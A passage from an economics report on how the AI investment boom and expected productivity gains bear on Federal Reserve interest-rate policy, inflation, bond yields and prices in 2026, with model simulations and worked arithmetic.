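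However, Greenspan's Fed mostly held its rate steady at a high level. The rate was 5.25 percent from early 1996 and 5.5 percent from March 1997. Core consumer price inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell from around 3 percent towards 2 percent, so the real rate stayed above 3 percent, as Musalem points out. In autumn 1998 the Fed cut the rate to 4.75 percent, but it was responding to financial crises in Asia, Russia and Brazil and to the collapse of the hedge fund LTCM. It began raising the rate again in June 1999, and six increases took it to 6.5 percent by May 2000.

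Productivity growth was one of several forces that brought inflation down. Musalem also lists shrinking budget deficits, lower military spending after the Cold War, expanding global trade and migration, and a recession in Asia that made commodities cheaper. He thinks these other forces are now absent or working in the opposite direction. Even at the time, some Fed officials, including governor Larry Meyer and Richmond Fed president Al Broaddus, emphasised that faster productivity growth raises the real interest rate.

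The 1990s are a good precedent for not raising rates merely because wages are rising, but a poor one for cutting rates from their 2026 level. Greenspan could wait to raise rates because policy was already fairly tight. In September 2026, the Fed's rate was just under 4 percent and prices had risen by about 3.6 percent in 12 months, so the real rate was only about 0.3 percent.

### What Warsh has done as chair

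Before he took over the Fed in May 2026, Warsh had argued that AI could become a powerful force for lower inflation, according to *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (Schmedders, 2026). As chair, he has treated this as an open question. In his speech to the annual central bankers' conference at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), he said that the potential for much faster growth was rising. He asked whether and when AI would raise productivity substantially and permanently, and whether it would complement workers or compete with them. He also asked whether the next models would need even more capital or help to find a cheaper way to build models. A Fed task force is studying these questions, but he said that its recommendations would "have no bearing" on current decisions.

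Less than three weeks later, on 16 September, the Fed voted unanimously to raise its rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh describes productivity growth as strong and investment as robust, but says inflation has been too high for too long. Fed officials' median projection for the appropriate rate, to which Warsh did not contribute, was 4.1 percent at the end of both 2026 and 2027.

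In October the Fed left its rate unchanged, though governor Lisa Cook and the Cleveland Fed's president, Beth Hammack, wanted another quarter-point increase, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Irwin's *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (2026) reports that policymakers had signalled they might well raise the rate again by the end of the year. Fed chairman Warsh continued to gather evidence at a Fed conference in November, where technology executives reported large productivity gains and the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's effect on the economy, according to Brown's *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (2026).

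Warsh may still believe that AI expands supply, and he may still want to cut rates once inflation is under control. But he has not used AI's expected productivity gains as a reason to tolerate inflation of 3.6 percent.

### Surprise gains and anticipated gains

Goolsbee argued at the Hoover Institution in May 2026 that the same productivity gain can call for a lower or a higher interest rate, depending on whether people expected it. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) explains the simulations behind his speech. In the model, firms produce with labour alone, prices and wages adjust slowly, and the central bank follows a Taylor rule with an up-to-date r*. Productivity growth then runs one percentage point above its usual rate for ten years.

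In the first simulation, each productivity gain is a surprise, and people always expect growth to return to normal. They have no reason to spend in advance, so r* doesn't change. Wages lag behind productivity, so unit costs fall and inflation drops. Output runs somewhat above its potential, but the lower inflation has a larger effect on the central bank's decision, so it keeps its rate about 0.75 points lower throughout the ten years.

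In the second simulation, everyone knows from the start that the gains are coming. Households therefore want to spend before most of the extra capacity exists, and the central bank has to set a higher interest rate to persuade them to wait. Inflation and output behave much as in the first simulation, but the policy rate is about 0.5 percentage points higher while the surge lasts.

The difference comes from r*. Since inflation and output are about the same in both cases, the size of the rise in r* follows from the other figures (all in percentage points):

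| | Surprise | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of inflation and output on the policy rate | −0.75 | about −0.75 |
| Effect of r* on the policy rate | 0 | about +1.25 |
| Change in the policy rate | −0.75 | +0.50 |

People presumably anticipate only some of AI's gains. If the effects scale in proportion, they cancel out when people anticipate 60 percent of the gain, because −0.75 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 0. The model would then support a rate cut if people anticipate less than that and a rate increase if they anticipate more.

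Goolsbee argues that Greenspan was right to hold off on raising rates in the mid-1990s, because the productivity gains were a surprise, but that by 1999 everyone was talking about the new economy and spending accordingly, so the Fed had to raise rates. An Axios newsletter reduces the argument over AI to whether 2026 is more like 1995 or 1999.

Fed governor Chris Waller, who shared the panel with Goolsbee, thought the model exaggerated how much people spend in anticipation of future income. People are slow to change their habits, and many cannot borrow against a pay rise that hasn't happened. The Chicago Fed economists added both features to the model, with about a third of households spending all they earn, and still found that anticipated gains raise the rate. Anticipated gains raised the rate even when 99 percent of households spent all they earned.

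That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because households that never save can't respond to the interest rate. The remaining 1 percent therefore determine it alone, however small their share of total spending. The economists concede that the result could change if the model included the many people whose wealth is tied up in a house or a college fund. The model also assumes that nobody expects to lose from AI. If workers fear for their wages, as in Maresca's 2026 paper, an anticipated boom could lower r* instead.

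### When the central bank misses a rise in the natural rate

A cautious central bank might leave its estimate of r* alone and react only when inflation appears, but waiting has a drawback. Suppose r* is 1 percent, inflation is at the 2 percent target and output is at capacity, so the Taylor rule gives a policy rate of 3 percent. AI then raises r* permanently to 2 percent. A central bank that notices the change raises its rate to 4 percent, and inflation stays at 2 percent.

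Another central bank doesn't notice that r* has changed and keeps using 1 percent for it in its rule. For each percentage point the real rate is below r*, output rises 1 percent above capacity, and each 1 percent of excess output adds half a percentage point to inflation the following year.

| Year | Inflation | Output above capacity | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
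| 5 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| Eventually | 4.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The second central bank's policy rate is higher than the first's by year 3 and ends up two points higher. Inflation stops rising only when the real rate reaches 2 percent. The rule raises the real rate by half a point for every point of inflation above target, so inflation must be two points above target to make up for the point of r* that the rule leaves out. If the rule raised the real rate by a full point instead, the overshoot would be one point.

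The Chicago Fed economists find something similar when they rerun their simulation of an anticipated surge with a central bank that ignores r*. Inflation rises above target instead of falling below it, the economy overheats much more, and the central bank eventually has to raise its rate further than if it had acted at the start. Because their surge lasts only ten years, inflation falls below target after about five years.

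The opposite mistake is just as harmful in this example. If r* stays at 1 percent but the central bank believes that AI has raised it to 2 percent, inflation falls towards zero, and output is below capacity while it falls. A one-point error in either direction is quite possible, since estimates from the four models that Christensen and Rudebusch used could differ by about that much on the same day.

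### News of gains a year ahead

In the St. Louis Fed exercise described earlier, by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, people learn that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters. The two economists also tried holding the Fed's rate constant throughout, which bears directly on the argument for early cuts. The table shows this case alongside the two already described.

| | Gains arrive and the Fed reacts to inflation | Gains arrive but the Fed holds its rate constant | Gains never arrive |
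|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Output growth and inflation rise, and the Fed raises its rate | Output growth and inflation rise by considerably more | Same as in the first case |
| From the fourth quarter | Capacity grows, inflation falls towards 2%, and the Fed cuts | Inflation stays above target | Output and investment growth fall sharply, inflation stays high, and the Fed keeps its rate above normal |

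In the Chicago Fed's model, inflation does not rise in the first year, probably because productivity gains begin immediately and the central bank responds to r* from the start.

The middle column is the most relevant to the case for lower rates. If the Fed held its rate steady to accommodate the boom, inflation would not be low when the productivity gains arrived. Higher productivity raises the natural rate, so an unchanged policy rate becomes looser just as the economy needs less stimulus.

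The last column describes the outcome central bankers fear most, weak growth with high inflation. But Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's own later paper, *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (2026), casts doubt on it. Firms again prepare for gains that don't appear, but this time inflation falls below target. In the newer model, firms have to train staff and reorganise their work before a technology makes them more productive. When the technology disappoints, they have done more of this than they need, so they stop investing and hire less. Workers then earn and spend less, and the economy goes into an ordinary slump. The Fed could respond by cutting rates, whereas in the earlier model it would have to keep them high while growth was weak.

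### Whether higher rates would delay AI

Some people argue for lower rates because cheaper borrowing would speed up investment in AI and bring the productivity gains forward. If they are right, delaying those gains would be a serious drawback of raising rates early, and the newer model was built to measure that delay.

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan suppose that the best available technology improves permanently by 1 percent. Under their estimate of the Fed's usual rule, spending on training and reorganisation immediately rises by about 7 percent. Measured productivity falls by about 0.4 percent at first, as in the J-curve described earlier. Total hours worked rise by 1.4 percent, workers earn and spend more, and inflation goes up before the gains arrive. If the Fed instead focuses aggressively on inflation, hours rise by only 0.6 percent and inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less.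 Firms do nearly the same amount of training and reorganisation in both cases, so the gains arrive at nearly the same time.

This depends heavily on the model's assumption that firms get almost nothing from a new technology until they have reorganised, and that no other spending can replace that work. Firms in the model therefore reorganise even if borrowing is expensive. Investment in data centres, and especially in long-lived power stations, could be more sensitive to interest rates than spending on staff training.

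Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also examined loans from large American banks. From the start of 2023, credit for investment grew about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, although their loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. This fits the model, but we would expect the same pattern from any strong rise in demand for loans. The comparison also doesn't show how much more those firms would have borrowed if rates had been lower.

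AI could also lead to lower rates by shifting income from workers to owners, who save more. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan cite work by Fornaro and Wolf in which this shift reduces total spending and pushes inflation below target, giving the central bank reason to cut. But Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan find that if firms must invest before they can automate, the investment first raises employment and spending temporarily.

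### Where other officials stand

Most Fed officials who have spoken about AI expect it to raise rates or at least not to lower them. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) quotes governor Michael Barr saying that the AI boom "is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, took a more balanced position in February in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* (Jefferson, 2026). He warned that demand from AI investment could raise inflation temporarily unless the Fed offset it, and that lasting productivity gains would probably raise the neutral rate, at least for a time. But he also hoped that productivity growth would help bring inflation down in 2026, and thought the Fed would have less need to restrain the economy as a precaution if the public trusted it to return inflation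 to 2 percent. Inflation instead rose from about 2.9 percent in December 2025 to 3.6 percent in August 2026.

Musalem would restrain the boom first and cut rates later if the productivity gains materialise. His main concern is the public's trust in the Fed. In the 1970s, the Fed overestimated productivity growth and blamed inflation on oil, and it took a severe recession to bring inflation down again. With inflation already too high, he thinks worried investors could demand higher long-term rates if the Fed tolerated more of it in the hope of gains from AI. A cut intended to help AI firms would then make their borrowing more expensive. The AI boom itself can also raise long-term rates. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September list heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure among the reasons market commentators gave for higher Treasury yields.

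Goolsbee has become steadily more worried. In May he told a Bank of Japan conference that "the bigger the hype about future productivity, the more rates may need to rise", Reuters reported. He added that an oil shock or supply-chain disruption would make matters worse by reducing what the economy can produce just when people want to spend more. In November he called inflation "disturbingly high" and partly blamed data-centre construction and other AI investment, according to CBS News.

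Academic economists expect smaller effects in both directions. The University of Chicago's Clark Center and the *Financial Times* asked 45 of them about the AI boom, and 58 percent thought it would likely change inflation by 0.2 percentage points or less, according to GlobeSt. Even if AI lowered inflation by 0.2 points, the Taylor rule would justify a cut of only 0.3 points. Robeco's *Divergent* cites a February 2026 Clark Center poll in which nearly 60 percent expected a negligible effect on the neutral rate. If these economists are right, AI gives the Fed little reason to move rates in either direction, and both Warsh and Goolsbee have overstated its importance for current policy.

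### How much people expect, and when output catches up

The two sides could agree on the same model and still recommend different rates, because they disagree about how much of the productivity gain people already expect and how soon the economy will be able to produce more.

High share prices suggest that investors expect large productivity gains. The Chicago Fed economists also point to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which economists, technology workers and the public all expected faster productivity growth. But the surveyed economists' median forecast was 2.5 percent a year by 2050, which is well above the 1.1 percent average of 2011 to 2019 but no faster than the average since 2023. People who expect growth to continue at its recent pace may not feel much richer, and investors with large gains on their shares may spend only a little of them.

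The evidence on timing is also mixed. Labour productivity has accelerated, which supports Warsh's case. However, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan report that total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, has grown by 1.16 percent a year since the start of 2023, close to the 1.11 percent of the past ten years. Fed staff think the recent acceleration probably has causes older than generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). In May, Musalem's staff estimated a 25 percent chance that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth.

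Uncertainty about inflation mattered more than uncertainty about AI for the rate decision in late 2026. The table applies the Taylor rule to the three natural rates implied by Paulson's scenarios, assuming output is at capacity. One column uses the 3.2 percent core inflation that Warsh reported in September, and the other uses the 2.3 percent inflation that Fed officials projected for 2027.

| Scenario for AI and productivity | Natural rate | Policy rate with 3.2% inflation | Policy rate with 2.3% inflation |
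|---|---|---|---|
| Growth slips back to its pace in the 2010s | 0.5% | 4.30% | 2.95% |
| Surge of several years | 1.1% | 4.90% | 3.55% |
| Lasting rise in growth | 1.5% | 5.30% | 3.95% |

The actual rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent. The rule gives a higher rate than that with current inflation, even if AI disappoints, but a lower one with projected inflation, unless AI permanently raises growth. Switching from current to projected inflation lowers the rule's rate by 1.35 percentage points, more than the one-point difference between the worst and best AI scenarios. The inflation projection also depends partly on the rate decision, because the officials who made it assumed that the Fed would set its rate at the level they considered right, which for the median official was 4.1 percent.

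## What the AI investment boom has done to the economy so far

Some of the inflation the Fed was fighting in late 2026 came from the AI build-out. By then, spending on data centres was large enough to affect American growth, prices and bond sales, but AI's effect on productivity was still hard to find in national statistics.

### Capital spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. The table shows those plans alongside figures from Horwich and from Wachter and Wachter.

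| Year | Capital spending | Firms counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | Five |
| 2024 | About $200 billion | Five |
| 2025 | $380 billion | Five |
| 2026 | $720 to $740 billion (planned) | Four |
| 2027 | About $1,000 billion (forecast) | Four or five |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024 for only four firms, probably because he includes equipment the firms lease. Even from that higher starting point, spending has almost tripled in two years.

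The 2026 plans equal about 2.3 percent of American GDP and 13 percent of the country's $5.5 trillion of private investment. McKay expects the share of private investment to approach 20 percent. These ratios overstate what the firms spend on AI in the United States, because the plans include sites abroad and investment in things other than AI. About a third of Amazon's spending in the third quarter, for example, went to businesses other than cloud computing. Aldasoro and colleagues use a narrower measure, which covers data centres, the equipment inside them and factories that make computing hardware. In July 2026, they put this spending at 0.8 percent of American GDP.

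Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment accounted for roughly 65 percent of American growth over three quarters (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*). Slok adds that the true share is probably smaller because firms import much of the equipment. An imported $100 server adds $100 to investment and $100 to imports, which statisticians subtract, so buying it leaves GDP unchanged.

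Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Shortages and politics could slow them down. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and in November voters in 44 places approved restrictions on data centres.

### From profits to debt

Free cash flow is the money a firm has left from its operations after paying for capital investment. The four firms' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. (The New York Fed put the point when the largest firms' investment overtook their operating income earlier, in 2025, presumably because it counted different firms or different spending.) If the four firms raise their investment by another $270 billion in 2027 and their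 operations bring in no more cash, they will need over $200 billion from outside. Their operations will probably bring in more, and Amazon has told investors that it can fund its plan.

The largest AI spenders sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, double the $108 billion for all of 2025, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). Aldasoro and colleagues cite figures for a wider group of AI firms, whose bond sales rose from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025. Their share of all bonds sold by non-financial companies rose from about 4 to 8 percent. AI firms' debt to private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025.

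Bond sales leave out much of the demand for savings. Google has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years. Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre projects that will cost $41 billion, so other investors have to provide most of the money. Meta will rent the data centres once they open in 2028 and 2029. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, worries that regulators can't see who would bear the losses if the expected revenue failed to appear. He cites a Morgan Stanley projection that firms will need $1.5 trillion of outside funding for AI infrastructure through 2028, about half the total cost.

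The closest precedent is the telecoms and internet boom of the late 1990s. But American companies as a group depend far less on borrowing than they did then, according to *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026). This time, a few very profitable firms are doing most of the spending.

### Why total investment has hardly grown

Unlike the AI boom, the 1990s boom also raised total investment. Horwich finds that American private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction shrank while spending on computing equipment grew. In October 2026, Warsh said that capital expenditure was historically high as a share of GDP. Both can be true if Warsh meant business investment, which excludes housing. He also had newer figures, which showed that business investment was growing at about a double-digit pace and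 had begun to spread beyond technology.

If total investment has stayed flat, AI may have raised interest rates a lot or not at all. In the invented economy at the start of this report, savers put aside $1,000 billion at a rate of 2 percent, and data centres add $200 billion to the investment that firms want. If savers put aside the same amount whatever the rate, total investment stays at $1,000 billion, and the rate has to rise to 6 percent to push out $200 billion of other projects. If home-builders have already cancelled $200 billion of projects for unrelated reasons, the data centres take their place, and total investment is still $1,000 billion but the rate stays at 2 percent.

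The United States seems to be somewhere between these two cases. The Fed had finished its steep rate increases by 2023, before most of the AI spending, so AI did not cause the first part of housing's decline. But the 30-year real yield rose by more than a percentage point between the end of 2022 and March 2026, even though the Fed's own rate ended that period lower than it began. Demand from AI firms is one possible reason long-term borrowing became more expensive. Data centres also compete with housing for materials and builders, which raises the cost of a new house at any interest rate.

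By late 2026, AI's effect had become harder to separate from the Fed's. According to minutes of the Fed's October meeting quoted by Lichtenberg, "almost all" officials thought further rate increases would probably be appropriate, and many of them mentioned AI's effect on prices. If the Fed raises rates partly because of data centres and a family can then no longer afford a mortgage, both AI and the Fed have helped crowd out that house.

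Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, thinks the Fed has little influence over AI demand. To offset it, he says, the Fed would have to create near-recessionary conditions for borrowers who do respond to interest rates, such as small businesses and people with mortgages. One reason AI demand responds less is that interest is a small part of the cost of short-lived assets. About 65 percent of Google's infrastructure investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years.

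Weakness in housing has therefore probably limited AI's effect on interest rates so far. AI may have mainly kept rates from falling as far as they otherwise would have. If housing recovered while data-centre spending kept growing, both would draw on the same savings and put much more upward pressure on rates.

### Spending out of stock wealth

AI has also raised consumption through share prices. The S&P 500 rose by 80 percent between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026. A household that owned $1 million of shares at the start gained $800,000. McKay estimates that people spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth, so this household would spend $24,000 more a year. A household that started with $10,000 of shares would spend $240 more a year.

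McKay's national estimate of the extra spending, 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP, is roughly $160 to $320 billion a year. If people spend 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth, that implies $5 to $11 trillion of extra wealth. This wealth raises the level of spending, so it adds to growth only while share prices are rising. Spread over the three years and eight months of the rise, the extra spending added about 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. A lasting fall in share prices would remove that extra spending.

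AI firms account for only part of the gain. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI firms' share of the American stock market's value rose from 24 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2025. If those were their shares at the start and end of the 80 percent rise, then as the market grew from 100 to 180, AI firms would have grown from 24 to 72, contributing 48 of the 80 points.

The Federal Reserve's September minutes attribute the rise in share prices in 2026 entirely to higher actual and expected earnings, not to investors paying more for each dollar of profit. But much of chipmakers' earnings comes from other technology firms' spending on data centres, so a cut in that spending would reduce both earnings and stock wealth.

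Average hourly earnings rose by 3.1 percent in the year to August 2026, while prices rose by about 3.6 percent, so an hour's pay bought, on average, slightly less than a year earlier. Consumer spending still grew strongly, which fits McKay's view that wealthy shareholders have supported it.

### Memory chips, electronics, electricity and steel

The clearest AI-related price rises are in goods that data centres use, or that share parts with them. AI firms have increased their investment far more than the chipmakers that supply them have, so chips have become scarce. Companies that make tablets and games consoles have to pay the same higher prices for memory and storage. Like Apple, Nintendo blamed those costs when it raised the price of its Switch 2 console.

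Building data centres adds to demand for steel, and steelmakers say that the centres' electricity use has made power more expensive, which raises the cost of making steel. American export prices for goods with a high AI content rose markedly over two years, while other export prices fell or barely changed.

These are changes in relative prices, and general inflation in 2026 had other large causes. Fed staff attributed the increase in inflation between August 2025 and August 2026 mostly to past tariff increases, higher energy and input costs from geopolitical conflict (chiefly the war with Iran), and higher prices for technology goods.

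If technology goods make up 2 percent of household spending, a 10 percent rise in their prices adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation. At that share, their prices would have to rise by about 80 percent in a year to account for the whole gap between 3.6 percent inflation and the Fed's 2 percent target. AI could therefore be a main cause of inflation only if it had also raised costs in many other industries.

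Officials saw some signs of this in October. Several said that price pressure was spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction", although the "vast majority" said that high energy prices were still contributing to inflation. Most judged wage growth to be broadly consistent with 2 percent inflation, so a general wage-price spiral did not seem to be under way.

The three causes may last for different lengths of time. A tariff raises prices once, and its direct effect drops out of the annual inflation rate after a year. Oil prices can fall when a war ends. AI-related prices will keep rising as long as orders for chips and power grow faster than supply, and they could fall once new factories and power stations catch up.

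### What the productivity figures show

At a press conference in July 2026, Warsh said the economy was in "a race" between efficiency gains and business spending that pushes up prices. Klein, who quotes the remark, calculates that American workers produced about 2 percent more per hour in the second quarter of 2026 than in the year before. That growth is only slightly faster than the trend from 2004 to 2019.

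Later revisions would raise Klein's 2 percent figure to about 2.3 percent, if hours worked and the figures for 2025 stay the same. In October, Warsh said that the estimate of annual growth for the first half of 2026 had risen from 1.8 to 2.4 percent. Over half a year, that difference adds about 0.3 percent to output.

Output per hour can also rise without any improvement in technology, because workers have more machines or work harder. Total factor productivity is meant to exclude such changes. Suppose that output grows by 3 percent, hours by 1 percent and the capital stock by 4 percent, and that capital receives a third of income. Output per hour then grows by 2 percent, but total factor productivity grows by only half as much:

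3 − (⅔ × 1) − (⅓ × 4) = 1 percent

If more intensive use of workers and machines also added 0.5 percent to output, the gain in efficiency would be only 0.5 percent. An investment boom can therefore raise output per hour well before firms find better ways to work. Horwich reports that the San Francisco Fed's estimate of the gain in efficiency alone has been trending down since 2024.

There are good reasons to expect a delay. Nearly 90 percent of companies told the consultancy McKinsey that they were using AI in 2025, but many firms are still experimenting with it. McKay points out that electricity and computers took decades to change how firms produced things. The industries that adopt AI first are also too small to move the national average much. Information services make up about 6 percent of GDP, so a 10-percentage-point rise in productivity growth there would raise national growth by only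 about 0.6 points.

AI's contribution may also be too small to detect yet. Aldasoro and colleagues find that the median estimate of its effect on total factor productivity is about 0.5 percentage points a year, slightly less than the revision to growth in the first half of 2026. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate gain, but not with a large one having reached the whole economy by mid-2026. McKay thinks AI has so far added more to demand than to the economy's capacity. He also doubts that early productivity gains will make data centres easier to build, because AI helps with different tasks.

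### Interest rates and bond yields in 2026

In September, the Fed raised rates to between 3.75 and 4 percent, its first increase in three years (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high*, 2026). In October, Cook and Hammack dissented, the first time since 1992 that a governor and a regional president had done so together (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026). By 1 December, investors fully expected another quarter-point increase on 9 December (Dow Jones, *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations*, 2026).

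The next table shows closing bond yields for 3 December, taken from *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service Yicai. The last column is the difference between the other two. This difference reflects expected inflation and a premium for the risk that the expectation is wrong.

| Maturity | Treasury yield | TIPS (real) yield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.86% | 2.81% | 2.05 points |
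| 10 years | 5.07% | 2.93% | 2.14 points |
| 30 years | 5.42% | 3.31% | 2.11 points |

Investors evidently expected inflation to fall back towards 2 percent fairly soon, so fear of lasting inflation doesn't explain the high yields. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) likewise finds that the real yield accounted for most of the rise in the 10-year yield between late February, just before the Iran war, and late September. By November, long-term real yields were at their highest in more than two decades (EconoTimes, *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession*, 2026).

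Expected Fed increases explain much of the rise at short maturities. The two-year Treasury yield was about a percentage point above the Fed's rate, which suggests that investors expected several more increases. They explain less about the distant future. The 10-year and 30-year real yields in the table imply an average real rate for years 10 to 30 of:

(30 × 3.31 − 10 × 2.93) ÷ 20 = 3.5 percent

The yields that Halperin had earlier given Benzell and Fradkin implied a rate of 3.0 percent. The Fed's decisions over the next year or two should have little effect on rates that far ahead, so investors must have either changed their minds about something more lasting or wanted a larger premium for holding long bonds.

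Investors and analysts told Robertson that AI borrowing was a leading cause, while governments were also borrowing heavily. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute called the competition for capital "relatively unprecedented in recent times". AI firms also have to pay well above Treasury yields. According to the Fed's September minutes, this is because they are selling so much debt and will take a long time to repay it. Some of the effect of their borrowing is therefore on their own interest rates rather than the government's.

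Brooks blames the federal deficit instead. The deficit was about $1.9 trillion, or 6 percent of GDP, more than five times what the largest AI firms were on course to raise from bonds in 2026. A large deficit by itself explains high yields better than rising yields, but investors may also have become more worried about it, which would push yields up.

In early November, AI shares fell as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. Brooks used the sell-off to test whether expected AI investment had been holding up long-term yields, in which case those yields should have fallen too. The two-year and ten-year yields did fall, but the rate that bond prices implied for the decade starting ten years later did not. Brooks concludes that fiscal stress, not AI, had raised long-term yields.

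One week is weak evidence for this conclusion, especially when a strong jobs report pushed yields up that week. A data-centre boom that lasts several years should also mainly affect rates over those years, but the yields covering that period are the ones that fell. That fall is not clear evidence of AI's effect either, because investors buy Treasuries for safety when shares drop. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) describes investors doing this during an AI sell-off in October, before fear of Fed rate increases pushed yields back up.

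Max Kitson, a rates strategist at Barclays, told Robertson that strong growth and the end of central banks' bond-buying had also contributed. But high real rates may not last. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard finds that estimates of the natural rate have moved closely with workers' share of GDP, which is still falling. According to Reuters, he argues that either this share must recover or the talk of permanently higher yields is probably wrong.

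AI probably accounts for a modest part of the rise in yields in 2026. Borrowing for AI is growing quickly but is still small compared with the government's, and the Dallas Fed forecast that AI-related bonds would add only about an eighth as much interest-rate risk as new Treasuries. Christensen and Rudebusch find that most of the rise in the natural rate came before 2026, and that the AI releases they studied lowered it.

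The boom has contributed to higher yields, which may eventually limit it. Ashok Bhatia of the investment firm Neuberger told Robertson in August that real yields of 3 to 4 percent would start to slow economic growth. The 30-year real yield has since moved into that range.

### Effects outside the United States

Countries that make AI hardware have gained from the boom, and countries that import it have paid more. Aldasoro and colleagues measure this with the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. If a country exports $100 billion of chips and their price rises by 20 percent, it can buy $120 billion of imports with the same number of chips. The country can buy more even though its real GDP, which measures how much it produces, hasn't changed.

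South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have benefited in this way, but the gains are narrow. Five firms earned 43 percent of South Korea's export income in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier. Terms of trade have weakened in countries with more digital infrastructure, partly because imported equipment costs more. If the exporting countries save much of their extra income, some of it can pay for data centres elsewhere, which would reduce the pressure on interest rates.

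Aldasoro and colleagues compare 32 economies and do not find the displacement that Horwich describes in the United States. Since late 2023, business investment has grown faster in the countries that were better prepared for AI that year. Total investment is also higher in those countries, which suggests that business investment hasn't come at the expense of housing or public projects. But Horwich follows one country over time, and an average across countries could hide a fall in American housing. Better-prepared countries may also have invested more for other reasons.

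Real yields in Britain and Germany were also around their highest in more than a decade in August. On 27 November, the nominal 10-year yield was 5.2 percent in Britain and 3.3 percent in Germany, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). Savings can move between countries, so American technology firms can make borrowing more expensive in Europe even if they build little there. But Al Cattermole, a bond investor at Mirabaud Asset Management, told Robertson that in Europe, defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI spending. The European Central Bank has also raised its interest rate because of inflation from the conflict in the Middle East.

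## How falling unit costs turn into falling prices

The boom has so far pushed prices up, mainly for chips and power. The second phase should bring prices down. When AI does a task more cheaply, the firm's unit cost falls. Competition then determines how much of the saving reaches customers. The effect on the price index also depends on how much people spend on the product, so the index can fall by much less than the cost of the task.

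### From a cheaper task to a cheaper product

Suppose an insurance policy costs $500 a year to provide and sells for $550. Handling claims accounts for $100 of the cost, and AI can do that work for $25. The task is 75 percent cheaper, but the unit cost falls by only 15 percent, to $425.

Economists call the part of a cost change that reaches the price "pass-through". If several insurers have the same AI and compete for customers, the price falls by about the full $75. An insurer without rivals keeps some of the saving: in the textbook case, where sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, it cuts its price by half the saving, or $37.50. An insurer that is the only one of many to have the AI may hardly cut its price, because its rivals' costs are still $500. The AI supplier may also take a share. If it charges $90 to handle the claims instead of $25, only $10 of the saving is left for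 insurers and their customers.

If insurance makes up 2 percent of household spending, full pass-through lowers the price index by 0.27 percent, and the monopolist's cut lowers it by 0.14 percent.

For the economy as a whole, the split between customers and owners follows from the definition of labour's share of income:

price = labour cost per unit ÷ labour's share

A product might sell for $5.00, of which $3.00 pays for labour. If AI cuts the labour cost to $2.85 and labour's share of the price stays at 60 percent, the price falls to $4.75. If labour's share drops to 57 percent, the price stays at $5.00, and the owners of capital receive the whole saving.

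AI may also help firms to charge more. Horwich quotes a European Central Bank official, Piero Cipollone, who warns that pricing algorithms learn to charge collusive prices, and cites evidence from the Kansas City Fed that such pricing is spreading. Abo-Zaid's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (2026) cites research in which firms that adopted AI pricing tools raised their markups faster than others. But customers may get AI too. In CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028, software agents compare every seller for shoppers, and the commission that home-buyers' agents earn in big cities falls from 2.5–3 percent to under 1 percent.

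### Why the fall in the index fades

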